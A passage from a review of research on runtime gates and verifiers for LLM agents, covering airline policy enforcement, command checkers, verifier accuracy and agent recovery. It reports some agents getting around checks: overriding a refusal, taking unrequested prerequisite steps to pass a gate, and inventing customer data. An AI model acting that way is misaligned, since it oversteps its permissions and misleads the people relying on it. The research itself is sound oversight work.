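Reasoning helped this much only because the plan stated that each step happens once. In an earlier version without that sentence, and with a somewhat different schedule of requests, the reasoning agent succeeded in 29% of episodes with the transcript and 94% with enforcement. The comparison is cleaner for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a stronger model. With reasoning and only the transcript, it succeeded in 16 of 32 episodes without the sentence and in all 32 with it. A capable agent may need a written rule more than a program that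 enforces it.

The 98% figure is also weak evidence of the agent's ability, because a script that booked every request, whatever the status, would succeed in 99% of episodes behind the same gate. When the right response is to do nothing, refusing the wrong action is enough to correct the error, so the repair rate r is close to 1. But an airline agent whose ticket change is refused still has to find another way to get the traveller to San Francisco.

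Agents sometimes quoted a booking line while declining a request, and the researchers counted these replies as bookings. If they are counted as refusals instead, the four success rates for Qwen3-235B without reasoning become 50%, 79%, 90% and 98%, and the difference between directive and enforcement is no longer significant.

The gated versions used no more tokens than the plain transcript, even counting the matcher's calls. Agents replied more briefly to directives, and shorter replies save tokens at every later turn.

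### Why an accurate checklist wasn't enough

To find out why agents repeated finished work, Zhang and colleagues changed one thing at a time in 248 trap turns from the transcript version. Qwen3-235B repeated the work in 21% of the original turns, 10% of those with the checklist added, and 1% of those with the directive.

In most of the repeats, the agent never mentioned that the step was already done. It treated the request as a new order, checked the wrong condition (whether the prerequisites were complete), and booked the work when it found that they were.

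The agent relied heavily on its own earlier booking line. Deleting that reply raised the share of repeats to 79%. Agents also succeeded more often on ten-step plans with a status list they wrote themselves (70%) than with the accurate list the software showed them (55%), although nobody checked the agents' own lists.

### Larger plans and more prerequisites

The researchers varied the number of steps and, for 15-step plans, the density of prerequisites. These are the success rates for Qwen3-235B:

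| Plan | Transcript | Enforcement | Transcript, with reasoning | Enforcement, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 34% | 91% | 77% | 93% |
| 10 steps | 38% | 98% | 80% | 95% |
| 15 steps | 35% | 95% | 73% | 94% |
| 15 steps, denser prerequisites | 50% | 98% | 63% | 93% |
| 18 steps | 42% | 93% | 82% | 88% |

The benefit of enforcement doesn't grow steadily with the size of the plan, because every episode has the same number of traps: two requests for blocked steps, two mentions of finished steps and one question about a cancelled step. Each episode also has one legitimate repeat. A larger plan mostly adds easy requests. Without reasoning, the transcript agent averaged between 1.2 and 1.5 errors per episode at every plan size. In the earlier formula for long chains, n should therefore count the turns that could mislead the agent rather than all the steps in the plan.

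Denser prerequisites had no consistent effect either. The transcript agent did better on the denser plans without reasoning, but worse on them with reasoning. In a real project, more prerequisites would lead a user who doesn't know the plan well to ask for blocked steps more often, which might make a gate more useful. The experiment can't show this because it always includes two requests for blocked steps.

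### When the gate is wrong or incomplete

A gate needs an accurate record to work well. When Zhang and colleagues added errors to the record, the success rate with enforcement fell from 98% to 72% at an average of 0.8 errors per episode, and to 41% at about two.

In episodes with only one error, wrongly marking a step as done ruined 12 of 12, while deleting a prerequisite ruined 0 of 16. A false "done" makes the agent skip work that the user still needs, whereas a missing prerequisite matters only if someone asks for the step that depends on it too early. Keeping a log of receipts is useful because the software could undo nearly all the harmful changes by rebuilding the status from it.

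The matcher can also cause errors. When a second model reworded the user's requests, the matcher still identified the right step 97.6% of the time. But success with enforcement fell from 100% to 78%, and success with directives fell from 92% to 58%. Nearly all the mistakes came from one family of rewordings, such as "the major equipment acquisition" for "place the main equipment order". The matcher mistook this for another equipment step, so the software reported the work as done or blocked when it was neither, and the agent acted on that report. The transcript and checklist agents, which had no matcher, did no worse with the new wording.

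A gate can miss some errors even when its record is correct. When a request could refer to either of two available steps, the agent should have asked which one the user meant. Instead, it booked one of them in 32 of 111 such cases with enforcement and in 31 with only the transcript. As with the two credit cards, both actions were allowed, so the gate did not block either.

In a version with real software tools, when the user asked for a blocked step, Qwen3.6-35B sometimes carried out the prerequisites without being asked and then did the step. The gate allowed every action because each was permissible by the time the agent took it. A stricter gate that allowed only the requested step prevented this.

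### Enforcing an airline's policy

To test the gate on tasks they hadn't designed, Zhang and colleagues used the airline part of τ²-bench. Qwen3-235B turned the airline's written policy into 16 rules in a single call, and a program checked every attempted change to the records against those rules and the current database. In one task, the simulated customer asked to cancel a ticket that didn't qualify, and the agent tried to cancel it. The gate blocked the cancellation and returned the conditions for cancelling, such as a booking less than 24 hours old. The agent then explained these conditions to the customer and passed the task.

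The researchers also tested two weaker versions. One showed the agent the relevant state and rules, and the other refused a forbidden action once but allowed it if the agent repeated it. The table shows results for Qwen3-235B without reasoning, over two attempts at each of 50 tasks.

| Version | Tasks passed | Attempts with a wrong change to the records | Rule-breaking changes |
|---|---|---|---|
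| No gate | 39% | 54% | 26 |
| State shown | 52% | 38% | 4 |
| Refusal that the agent can override | 49% | 44% | 8 |
| Enforcement | 54% | 35% | 0 |

Enforcement raised the success rate by 15 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 4 to 26. It also stopped every action that broke the compiled rules, which the weaker versions did not. In one attempt, the customer claimed that a colleague had promised a cancellation, and the agent overrode the refusal as a goodwill gesture. But the three versions' success rates are too close to show that enforcement completes more tasks than showing the state alone.

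Qwen3.6-35B, a smaller but newer model, passed 73.0% of attempts without the gate and 75.5% with it, a difference well within chance. Only 3.5% of its attempts without the gate contained an action that the rules would have blocked, compared with 24% for Qwen3-235B. It typically erred by choosing the wrong flight or payment method for a change that the policy allowed.

These shares limit how much the gate can achieve, since it can directly affect only the attempts in which it would refuse something. A team can therefore estimate the largest possible gain before installing a gate by running the rules over logs of past attempts. Zhang and colleagues did this for another model, Qwen3.5-9B. They had decided in advance to test the gate only if it would act in at least 15% of attempts. It would have acted in 3%, so they skipped the test.

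The rules also need testing. The final set blocked none of the 49 correct changes in the benchmark's reference solutions, but the researchers had first used such solutions to correct two kinds of rule. When the model compiled the policy again without those corrections, the new rules would have blocked 10 of the 49, a false-alarm rate of about 20%. Translation into a formal planning language can be even less reliable. In the review by Dantas and colleagues, only 24.8% to 34.2% of models' translations had the right meaning on one benchmark.

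### When the agent has to recognise a cue

PM-Bench tests whether an agent remembers to do things at the right moment. It simulates a week in 80 short scenes and gives the agent 81 scored tasks. Some tasks become due at a certain time or when a hidden reading changes. Others become due when a cue appears in the text, such as buying stamps when the story reaches a post office. The score runs from 0 to 1 and is highest when the agent selects exactly the tasks that are due.

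| Version | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3.6-35B |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Checklist | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Directive | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Enforcement of the matcher's judgement | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Enforcement of recorded status only | 0.72 | 0.66 |

Here the checklist did best, or tied for best. It showed agents what each task was waiting for, so they acted less often at the wrong moment. The smaller model did worse when the matcher's decisions were enforced than when it had only the transcript. Its matcher detected only 37% of the tasks that were due. The gate refused an average of 21.5 selections per run, of which 16.8 (78%) were correct. All the runs used the same simulated week, so the exact scores may not carry over to other tasks.

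Zhang and colleagues conclude that enforcement is worthwhile when failures are frequent and can be identified from the recorded state. Both conditions held for Qwen3-235B on the airline tasks, but Qwen3.6-35B rarely made errors that could be identified this way. In τ²-bench's telecom tasks, errors were frequent but couldn't be identified from the state. Qwen3-235B made changes that weren't in the reference solution in 54% of attempts, often by turning on roaming, but every change was permissible. In the earlier formula, the detection rate d can't exceed the share of errors that can be identified from the state, and a poor matcher raises the false-alarm rate f.

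### Checking whether a command can run

Some checks need neither a task record nor a matcher. Althoubi's program for shell commands, which caught 95.8% of invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10.0% of valid ones, asks three questions before a command runs:

1. Is the command well formed? The shell's own parser decides.
2. Does the program it calls exist on this computer?
3. Does that program accept the options in the command? The checker compares them with a list it extracts from the program's help text.

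The stripped-down version described earlier uses only the first two checks. It caught every malformed command and every call to a missing program, which together made up half of the errors, and it raised no false alarms. It would catch a much smaller share of the errors from an agent that mostly gets the options wrong.

All 198 false alarms came from the third check, because its list lacked some valid options. Althoubi reduced the false-alarm rate to 7.0% by having the checker skip options with one dash and several letters, which are hard to interpret. This didn't lower the detection rate, but only because none of the test errors took that form. He recommends that the first two checks block a command and the third only warn the agent. That seems sensible, since the agent can ignore a mistaken warning.

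For file edits, Althoubi's safest program makes a change only if it finds the quoted text in one place, or a very close match that is clearly better than any other. It made one unnoticed wrong edit in 8,320 trials. But it applied only 51% of single edits to files that had changed in the meantime, while looser matching applied 98%. Looser matching put 2.3% of those edits in the wrong place without warning, and 39% when one edit changed several places in a file.

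It is unclear how often today's agents make such errors. Althoubi examined only 42 commands and 9 edits from a real model, and all were valid. Even with no errors in 42 commands, the true error rate for commands could be as high as about 7%.

### Models misjudge which rules a program can check

*Not Self-Decidable* tests whether language models can decide which rules to give to a program to check. Four models (Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B) classified individual conditions from rules as either checkable by a fixed procedure or requiring judgement.

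The models agreed almost perfectly on obvious cases. They agreed much less on 231 conditions from the EU's AI Act and guidance from FINRA, a US financial regulator. GPT-4o and Opus tended to classify conditions as needing judgement when a procedure would do, while Llama and Sonnet more often made the opposite mistake.

All four models tended to overestimate how many of the conditions in a working credit agent's rules a program could check. Of the 24 conditions that needed judgement, GPT-4o wrongly classified 17 as checkable, Sonnet 15, Llama 11 and Opus 7. A newer reasoning model misclassified 22, so better reasoning doesn't seem to solve the problem.

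The sample is small, with 73 conditions from a single agent. Each model's overclaiming rate is based on the 24 that need some judgement, so the confidence intervals are about 35 percentage points wide. The rule set's own grading method combined code and judgement for 20 of those 24, so calling them checkable was partly right. The other four depended entirely on judgement. The results are a good reason to distrust a model's sorting of rules, but they don't show how often models sort rules wrongly in general.

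One rule forbids the agent to record a customer's consent unless the customer has explicitly given it. A program can't check this by reading the record's consent field, because the agent fills in that field itself. The mistake is tempting because the field makes the rule look like a simple lookup. The airline's 24-hour rule doesn't have this problem, because the booking system records the time. Zhang and colleagues' software also avoids it by ignoring an agent's claim to have finished a step.

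Asking several models doesn't help if they make the same mistake. All four models called 41 of the credit agent's conditions checkable, but 7 of those needed judgement. The paper's alternative is to write the check and test it. The check may read only fields that the agent can't write to. Its result must change when the relevant facts change, and stay the same when only the wording does. This procedure accepted 20 conditions, of which 3 needed judgement. It was hardly more accurate than the unanimous vote (85% against 83%) and left many more conditions for a model to judge.

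*Not Self-Decidable* argues that regulated firms face too many rules for people to sort by hand, so software must sort them while the agent is running. This argument is less convincing than the paper's results. As the paper itself says, whether a rule needs judgement depends on the rule and not on the case, so a firm has to sort each rule only once. A compliance department could sort even several thousand rules by hand. Its staff could also split mixed rules, such as the one on disclosing conflicts of interest, so that a program checks the deadline and a judge checks the rest.

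## How well verifiers judge as tasks get harder

A program can check the deadline for a conflict-of-interest disclosure, but a language model usually has to judge whether the conflict is material. The model may judge worst on the tasks where the agent needs the most help, since a model that can't do a task may also be unable to tell whether another model has done it.

### Whether checking is easier than doing

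Some problems are clearly easier to check than to solve. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, use the example of graph colouring, in which every point in a network gets one of a few colours and connected points must have different colours. Finding a valid colouring can take a very long search, but checking one only requires looking at each connection once.

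For other problems, checking can be as hard as doing. Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations On Some Basic Limitations of Transformer-Based Language Models*, consider a claim to have found the shortest route through 20 cities. Comparing that route with every alternative takes about 6 × 10¹⁶ comparisons. They argue that a language model can't, in general, verify another model's work:

1. A model performs about N²·w operations for each token it writes, where N is the length of the text and w is the number of values that represent each token. This number doesn't depend on how hard the task is.
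2. Some tasks need more operations than that. A theorem from 1965 guarantees that a computer with enough extra time can always solve some problems that it couldn't solve before.
3. A model can therefore get such a task right only by luck.
4. Checking the result often takes at least as much work as the task itself, so a second model can't do it reliably either.

But a model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning does roughly 10,000 times as much work as it does for one token. Sikka and Sikka doubt that this helps, because the same limit applies to each token and reasoning budgets are too small for many complex tasks. They are right about a task that needs 6 × 10¹⁶ comparisons, but most checks on an agent's step need far less work. Their limit is also loose for inputs of moderate size. The theorem covers tasks that take n³ operations or more, where n is smaller than N. If w is 4,000, N²·w is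 larger than n³ for every n up to 4,000, so the argument doesn't rule out an n³ task of that size.

The route example also assumes the slowest way of checking. A standard algorithm, dynamic programming, finds the shortest route through 20 cities in roughly 400 million operations, which takes an ordinary computer seconds. Sikka and Sikka assume no such shortcut is used, but a verifier that can run code can use one. They also accept that a model combined with other software or models can do more than one model alone.

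Their example still helps in deciding what to check. One lookup can confirm an airline agent's claim that a flight goes to San Francisco. To confirm that the flight is the cheapest way to get there, the verifier has to search all the alternatives, which may take as much work as the original step.

### Checking proofs step by step

In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested verifiers on very hard mathematics. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote solutions to 80 recent problems from competitions such as the International Mathematical Olympiad. Mathematicians then spent more than 500 hours labelling the 1,860 steps of 200 solutions. They marked a step as wrong if it contained a mistake, lacked enough support or relied on an earlier mistake. They judged 58% of the steps correct by this standard.

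When the three models checked their own solutions, they nearly always judged a larger share of the steps correctly than they had solved correctly. Pandit and colleagues take this as a sign that verifying is easier than solving. However, it is easy to beat the solver's accuracy, because a verifier that approves every step is right exactly as often as the solver. Suppose half the steps in a solution are correct, and a verifier approves 97.5% of those but flags only 44% of the wrong ones. It judges 71% of the steps correctly, compared with the solver's 50%, but misses more than half of the errors.

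Those are Claude Sonnet 4's rates across the whole benchmark, calculated from the two averages that Pandit and colleagues report. Weaker verifiers approved almost every step. GPT-4.1 flagged about 14% of wrong steps and Llama-3.3-70B about 10%, and both flagged fewer than 2% of correct ones. GPT-5 did much better, judging at least 78% of each kind of step correctly.

A runtime verifier mainly has to catch the first error, because the later ones haven't happened yet. GPT-5's average accuracy on right and wrong steps was 87%, but only 71% when it had to name the first wrong step or confirm that there was none. Accuracy on this task rose to 77% when GPT-5 labelled every step and the researchers took the first one it had marked as wrong.

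### Harder questions and stronger models

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) varied question difficulty and the strength of the model answering. Fifteen models, including GPT-4o and open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, answered 4,444 questions in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, 64 times each. The researchers rated a question as harder if fewer of these attempts succeeded. Every model then judged a sample of every model's answers without seeing the correct answer. The samples contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers where possible.

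Verifiers rejected correct answers more often on harder questions, which raised the false-alarm rate f. The detection rate d did not change consistently with difficulty. The verifiers often solved the question themselves and compared the results, so an error in their own solution could lead them to reject a correct answer. On hard questions, 39.1% of the wrongful rejections contained such an error.

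The detection rate depended much more on which model had produced the answer. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models often contradict themselves or make other obvious errors. When a strong model overlooks a case early, the rest of its reasoning tends to follow consistently from the mistake, so the solution looks sound.

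A stronger verifier helped most on questions of medium difficulty. On hard mathematics questions, accuracy averaged over right and wrong answers levelled off at about 65%, where guessing would give 50%. This limit probably isn't permanent. GPT-5, which was not in the study, did much better on Pandit and colleagues' olympiad problems, although the two tests aren't directly comparable. But agents are improving too, and their remaining errors may become harder to catch as fast as verifiers improve.

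### What this does to the gain from a check

Harder tasks raise both the agent's error rate (ε) and the verifier's false-alarm rate (f) in the expected-gain formula. More errors give the verifier more to catch, but more false alarms reduce the gain from checking. Which effect is larger depends mainly on k, the loss from one false alarm. The table uses invented rates that follow the pattern Zhou and colleagues found, with r = 0.6, L = 100 and c = 1 as before.

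| Case | ε | d | f | Gain if k = 5 | Gain if k = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy task | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.05 | +0.56 | −1.58 |
| Hard task, same agent | 0.30 | 0.6 | 0.30 | +8.75 | −0.70 |
| Hard task, stronger agent | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.25 | −0.93 | −11.05 |

If a false alarm only makes the agent briefly reconsider (k = 5), the check helps far more on the hard task than on the easier one. If a false alarm makes the agent throw away correct work (k = 50), the check does more harm than good on both tasks. The check helps a stronger agent less, because the agent makes fewer errors and the verifier catches a smaller share of them. In the last row, the check does more harm than good even at k = 5.

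The table keeps the repair rate r fixed, although an agent probably repairs fewer of its errors on a hard task. Zhou and colleagues studied single answers to questions with known solutions, which differ from an agent's steps. A step's consequences may reveal an error that was invisible beforehand, and a long task can consist entirely of easy steps.

### Judging what an agent has done

In *As Expected?*, Zhu, Che and colleagues (2026) studied a verifier that works while an agent acts. The agent plans up to five actions at a time and writes down the result it expects from each action meant to do more than gather information. After each of these actions, the verifier compares the expected result with the actual one. If they don't match, the software discards the remaining actions and the agent makes a new plan.

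In a simulated household, the verifier compared written expectations with images. Zhu and colleagues labelled 300 of these comparisons by hand. They called a comparison easy if the action had failed, because nothing in the scene had changed, and hard if the action had succeeded, because the verifier had to recognise what had changed. The verifier was right in 202 of 232 easy cases (87.07%) and 44 of 68 hard ones (64.71%).

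Difficulty may not explain this result, because the correct verdict also seems to have differed between the easy and hard cases. Over the whole sample, 89.38% of the verifier's flags were justified, and it flagged 87.07% of the mismatches. These figures fit the counts exactly if every easy case was a mismatch and every hard case was a match. The verifier's 87% detection rate would then come only from easy cases and its 35% false-alarm rate only from hard ones, so the comparison couldn't show how either rate changes with difficulty.

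Even that many false alarms did little harm, because each one only made the agent plan again from where it was. The agent scored 59.5 out of 100 with the verifier and 48.9 when it carried out its planned actions unchecked. An agent that chose one action at a time scored 58.1 but used more tokens.

Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025) test the effect of difficulty more directly in *AgentSynth*. They built computer tasks by chaining one to six simple subtasks, which raised the average length from 5 steps at level 1 to 45 at level 6. Their verifier lists what the task requires, picks out the most relevant screenshots and decides whether the agent succeeded. It agreed with human judges in 88% of 100 sampled cases, and agreement declined only mildly from level 1 to level 6. Over the same levels, the success rate of an agent based on GPT-5.1 fell from 62% to 14%.

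One reason for the difference may be that a longer chain gives the verifier more to check without making any single judgement harder. For example, checking whether the agent saved a file under the right name is as easy in a task with six parts as in a task with one. Agreement can also stay high even when the verifier judges poorly. If 86% of attempts at the hardest level fail, a verifier that rejects everything will agree with the human judges 86% of the time.

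Xie and colleagues therefore also altered the results of successful attempts. The verifier accepted 12% of results with a subtle fault, such as a file name that was almost right, and 94% of results with an irrelevant change, such as a different window size. These rates correspond to d = 0.88 and f = 0.06, but the faults were artificial and left the rest of the attempt intact.

### The tendency to approve

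Andrade and colleagues found much lower detection rates when they tested models as verifiers on more than 1,200 attempts at web and desktop tasks. In one example, a user asks for the cheapest product of a certain kind, and the agent buys the first search result without comparing prices. The verifier approves the purchase and writes a plausible explanation of why it was correct. Andrade and colleagues call verifiers' tendency to favour whatever is in their context *agreement bias*.

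Having the verifier write out its reasoning raised its detection rate only slightly, and a majority vote over several judgements brought no further improvement on the web tasks. What helped was a second step before the judgement:

1. The verifier sees the task and the starting screen, but nothing the agent has done. It describes what a successful attempt would involve.
2. It then reads the agent's attempt and judges it with that description in view.

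The table shows results on the web tasks. Each pair gives the share of failed attempts the verifier rejected (d), then the share of successful attempts it rejected (f).

| Verifier | Ordinary judgement | With its own description first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 50% / 10% | 65% / 20% |
| GPT-4o | 54% / 15% | 73% / 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 54% / 11% | 77% / 25% |
| Gemini 2.5, reasoning at length | 65% / 16% | 83% / 27% |

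The method makes verifiers stricter with both good and bad attempts, so whether it helps depends on how often the agent fails. The agent in this test failed 57% of the time. For every 100 attempts, using the method with Gemini 2.5 without extended reasoning would catch about 13 more failures and wrongly reject about 6 more successes. If the agent failed only 10% of the time, Gemini would catch about 2 more failures and wrongly reject nearly 13 more successes.

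Some of these extra rejections may be justified, though. The benchmark's scoring script accepts the purchase of the first search result if it happens to be the cheapest, while the stricter verifier rejects it because the agent never compared prices.

Andrade and colleagues also let the verifier intervene whenever the agent declared a web task finished. An ordinary verifier left the success rate at 46% and used 1.5 times as many tokens as the agent alone. The stricter one raised it to 50% and used 1.9 times as many. On desktop tasks, the stricter verifier raised success from 21.4% to 24.5%.

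By contrast, Zhu and colleagues' image verifier flagged too much. Both it and the stricter web verifier compared the agent's work with a description written before the result was known. A verifier given such a description probably looks for something specific and may reject an attempt if it doesn't see it.

### Checking one's own work

In early results, a model checking its own work did not approve too readily. Stechly and colleagues had GPT-4 solve puzzles and then, in a separate call, judge its own solution. If it rejected the solution, it tried again, up to 15 times. In another version, a program judged the solution and reported only whether it was right. The table shows success rates on 100 puzzles of each kind. The last column comes from a larger test of GPT-4 as a verifier.

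| Puzzle | One attempt | GPT-4 checks itself | Program checks | Correct solutions GPT-4 rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make 24 from four numbers | 5% | 3% | 36% | 21% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 96% |
| Stacking blocks | 40% | 55% | 60% | 15% |
| Stacking blocks, with disguised terms | 4% | 0% | 10% | 97% |

On graph colouring, GPT-4 caught nearly all the wrong solutions, but only because it rejected almost everything. It discarded correct colourings, and its later attempts were worse, so its high detection rate was useless on its own. GPT-4 failed at checking even though, in theory, checking a colouring is far easier than finding one.

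These results are now mostly of historical interest because they come from a 2023 version of GPT-4. They also don't separate two possible causes, since the program was a different verifier from the agent and also never made a mistake. A test of whether a model has particular trouble with its own errors needs to compare several models on the same work.

Pandit and colleagues made this comparison with newer reasoning models. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught fewer errors in its own proofs than in those of the other two models. But GPT-5 also caught fewer errors in Gemini's proofs than in its own or Claude Sonnet 4's, so part of the reason is that Gemini's errors are hard to catch. GPT-5 did not have comparable trouble catching its own errors. Claude Sonnet 4's errors were the easiest for all three models, including Claude Sonnet 4 itself, to catch.

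Reasoning seems to be the larger change since GPT-4. On the same proofs, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B scored 61 out of 100 with little reasoning and 75 with a lot, on a measure that requires both catching errors and accepting correct steps. On the web tasks in the table, longer reasoning raised Gemini 2.5's detection rate from 54% to 65% but also increased false alarms.

A second model is not necessarily a better verifier just because it is different. Agreement bias also appeared when verifiers judged agents built on quite different models. A second model helps if it makes different mistakes, as some did on the checkers puzzle. A team can find out whether it helps by measuring d and f on the agent's past work.

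### Giving the verifier new information

A verifier that only rereads the transcript can't catch an error that leaves no trace there. For example, if an agent misreads a booking date and the transcript contains only the agent's note of it, the verifier has to look up the actual date to catch the error.

As a rough example, suppose 40% of an agent's errors are visible in the transcript and a careful reader catches 80% of those. The detection rate is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, and rereading can't raise it above 0.4. If a lookup also exposes 70% of the errors that aren't visible, the rate rises to 0.32 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.74. With the values from the first example (ε = 0.10, f = 0.1, k = 5), the gain per check rises from 0.47 to 2.99, so the lookup is worth adding if it costs less than 2.52 times as much as the original check.

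This may also be why voting among verifiers has helped so little. Pandit and colleagues combined up to 16 quick judgements from the smaller gpt-oss-20B and found no meaningful improvement over a single one. All the judgements used the same evidence, so the same errors were probably hard to see each time.

New information can also replace a difficult judgement with an easy one. Reading the result of a failed test is much easier than predicting from the code whether a program will work. Verifiers can make mistakes even in simple arithmetic. When Stechly and colleagues gave GPT-4 only expressions that did equal 24, it calculated 24 for 81.6% of them and marked 79.1% as correct. A calculator would have prevented most of the cases where it rejected a correct expression. A verifier that can run code also doesn't have to solve a hard calculation unaided before judging an answer, which was a common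 source of error in Zhou and colleagues' study.

How well a verifier judges also depends on the form of the information it receives. In two of Zhu and colleagues' simulated environments, the agent received a text description of each action's result. A small program that measured how similar this text was to what the agent expected caught every mismatch in their samples, and at least 96% of its flags were correct. The same kind of comparison was much harder for a full language model that had only an image.

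But new information helps a verifier catch an error only if it bears on that error. If a coding agent misunderstands a bug report and writes its own test, the test may contain the same misunderstanding and pass. Zhu and colleagues point out that an action can have the expected result and still be part of a bad plan. If the airline agent cancels the wrong reservation, a lookup afterwards will confirm that the cancellation went through. To catch this, the verifier has to compare the reservation number with the traveller's request before the agent cancels anything.

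## What the agent does after a rejection

If a gate stops the agent from cancelling the wrong reservation, the task still fails unless the agent then finds the right one. The repair rate r in the earlier formula is how often the agent recovers in this way after a rejection.

Even without a repair, the rejection can prevent harm, because the traveller keeps the ticket that the agent was about to cancel. To include this, we can split the loss L into the harm H that a wrong action does and the value V of a finished task. A check before the action prevents H whenever it catches an error, but V still depends on the repair:

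expected gain = ε·d·(H + r·V) − (1 − ε)·f·k − c

With the values from the first example (ε = 0.10, d = 0.8, f = 0.1, k = 5, c = 1), if a wrong action does no harm beyond the failed task (H = 0, V = 100), a check is worthwhile only if the agent repairs at least 18% of the errors the check flags. With H = 80 and V = 20 instead, a check has a net gain of 4.95 even if the agent never recovers. If an agent recovers badly, checking its payments can therefore still be worthwhile, but checking its code edits usually isn't.

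### Three agent designs on τ-bench

Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, studied recovery in 2,970 τ-bench conversations. They compared three designs:

- **Tool-Calling.** A model proposes an action and the software runs it.
- **Triad.** The same model first plans, then proposes an action, then verifies it on general grounds, such as whether the agent has identified the customer.
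- **Triad-Safety.** This works like Triad, but the verifier's instructions also contain the airline's or shop's rules.

When the verifier rejects an action, the software blocks it and passes on the reason, and the agent proposes another. After three rejections in a row, the software runs the latest proposal anyway.

τ-bench scores only the final database, so an agent can solve a task while breaking a rule. Sah and colleagues therefore separate successes that followed policy from those that broke it. An agent breaks policy if it changes records before identifying the customer, makes an irreversible change without the customer's consent, or invents data. In one shop conversation, the customer was reluctant to give details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the ZIP code 12345. The simulated shop accepted this, and the agent completed the task.

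In the table, each pair gives the share of all tasks solved, then the share solved within policy.

| Model | Tasks | Tool-Calling | Triad | Triad-Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Airline | 22.7% / 0.0% | 25.3% / 0.7% | 23.3% / 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Shop | 21.2% / 0.0% | 20.0% / 0.0% | 21.5% / 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B | Airline | 28.7% / 0.7% | 26.0% / 5.3% | 25.3% / 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B | Shop | 4.9% / 2.6% | 5.5% / 4.4% | 5.5% / 2.9% |

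Sah and colleagues report that the verifier intercepted up to 94.1% of proposals that broke policy, yet the agents' success rate within policy never rose above 5.3%. They conclude that verifiers can identify violations but agents can't find a permitted alternative. The designs with a verifier also used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens, an overhead they call the *verifier tax*.

### Was poor recovery the problem?

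The success rates after rejections give little support to that conclusion. Among the 1,980 conversations with a verifier, agents succeeded in 21.3% of those without errors, 18.7% of those with only rejections, 13.1% of those with only tool errors, and 7.7% of those with both. The success rate with only rejections was just 2.6 percentage points lower than without errors. Rejections may not have caused even that difference, since harder tasks lead to more mistakes and so to more rejections.

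Sah and colleagues report recovery rates of roughly 5% to 21%, but they count a recovery only when the whole conversation succeeds after at least one intervention. This is much stricter than r, because an agent can repair the rejected step and then fail for some other reason. Even perfect repair would probably give a recovery rate of only about 21%, since these agents succeeded in about a fifth of conversations in which nothing went wrong. Success after a rejection was also close to the average for the same setting. With Triad-Safety, GPT-OSS-20B solved 20.9% of airline tasks after a policy rejection and 23.3% overall, while GLM-4-9B solved 6.1% of shop tasks after a policy rejection and 5.5% overall.

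The agents also rarely got stuck after a rejection. Over 95% of the 2,414 runs of rejections ended after one rejection, and only 28 reached three in a row. So the agent nearly always came up with something the verifier accepted, although the verifier would accept an apology to the customer as easily as a real solution.

Much of the low success within policy probably comes from violations that the verifier let through. An audit found invented data in 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's shop conversations. Even if every conversation without a verifier contained invented data, so did at least 90% of those with one. The verifier had instructions to approve any search for a customer's ID, so it would have approved the "John Doe" lookup. Such a verifier seems unlikely to have intercepted 94.1% of the violations that the audit counted.

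To test whether agents ran out of time, Sah and colleagues varied the turn limit from 10 to 80 for GPT-OSS-20B on shop tasks. Success rose from 3.2% at 15 turns to 5.2% at 30 and then stopped rising, and almost none of the successes were within policy, so time doesn't seem to be the main problem there. However, the same model had solved about 21% of these tasks with 15 turns in the main experiment. The simulated customer's random behaviour differed between the two experiments, but that doesn't seem enough to explain such a large gap. GLM-4-9B did benefit from longer conversations. Without a verifier, its success on airline tasks rose from 14.7% after 10 turns to 28.7% after 30.

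The verifier doesn't account for all the extra tokens, because both designs with a verifier also have a planner. Sah and colleagues didn't test a planner without a verifier, so we can't tell how many tokens each role adds. Both models are small, and each acted as its own verifier. The experiment is good evidence that adding these roles to a weak model brings little benefit, but it doesn't measure how well agents repair rejected steps.

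An agent can recover from a rejection only if there is a permitted alternative, that alternative is still available, and the reason for the rejection is specific enough for the agent to find it. Other studies test these conditions more directly.

### Whether a permitted alternative exists

In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) built a gate for τ²-bench with rules written in Lean, a programming language that also lets developers prove their code is correct. They tested it with five Qwen models of 0.8 to 27 billion parameters and sorted the gate's 1,613 denials by what would have fixed each one.

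| What the agent should have done | Denials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Used one of its own tools instead | 534 | 33% |
| Taken an earlier step first, such as identifying the customer | 298 | 18% |
| Changed a value in the call | 252 | 16% |
| Obtained the customer's approval | 185 | 11% |
| Nothing, because the action was already done | 191 | 12% |
| Nothing, because the policy forbids the action | 153 | 9% |

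The agent could have continued by another route after 79% of denials. After the other 21%, the right response was to leave things as they were and explain why. This is easier than finding another route, as it was with the repeated bookings in Zhang and colleagues' tests. The agent also responds this way in one of the few recoveries that Sah and colleagues describe in detail. A customer claims to have booked ten hours ago and wants a refund, but the record shows an older booking. The verifier blocks the refund, and the agent explains the policy and passes the customer to a human colleague.

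When only a value in a call is wrong, software can sometimes find a permitted one itself. Sankar and colleagues wrote a program that tries small changes to a denied call and returns a version that it can prove the rules allow. It found a permitted version for 88 of the 252 calls with a wrong value, in a median time of 2 milliseconds. In 64 of the 88, the permitted version sent a refund to the original payment method.

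They ran this program only on saved conversations, so no agent received its suggestions. In 22 of the 88 cases, the agent later made the same change on its own, and 16 of those tasks succeeded, compared with 7 of the other 66. Agents that find the right change may also be better at the rest of the task, so suggesting it to the others might help less than these figures imply. A permitted call also isn't always what the customer wants. For example, she may have asked for the refund on a different card because she has closed the original account.

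### Naming the fault

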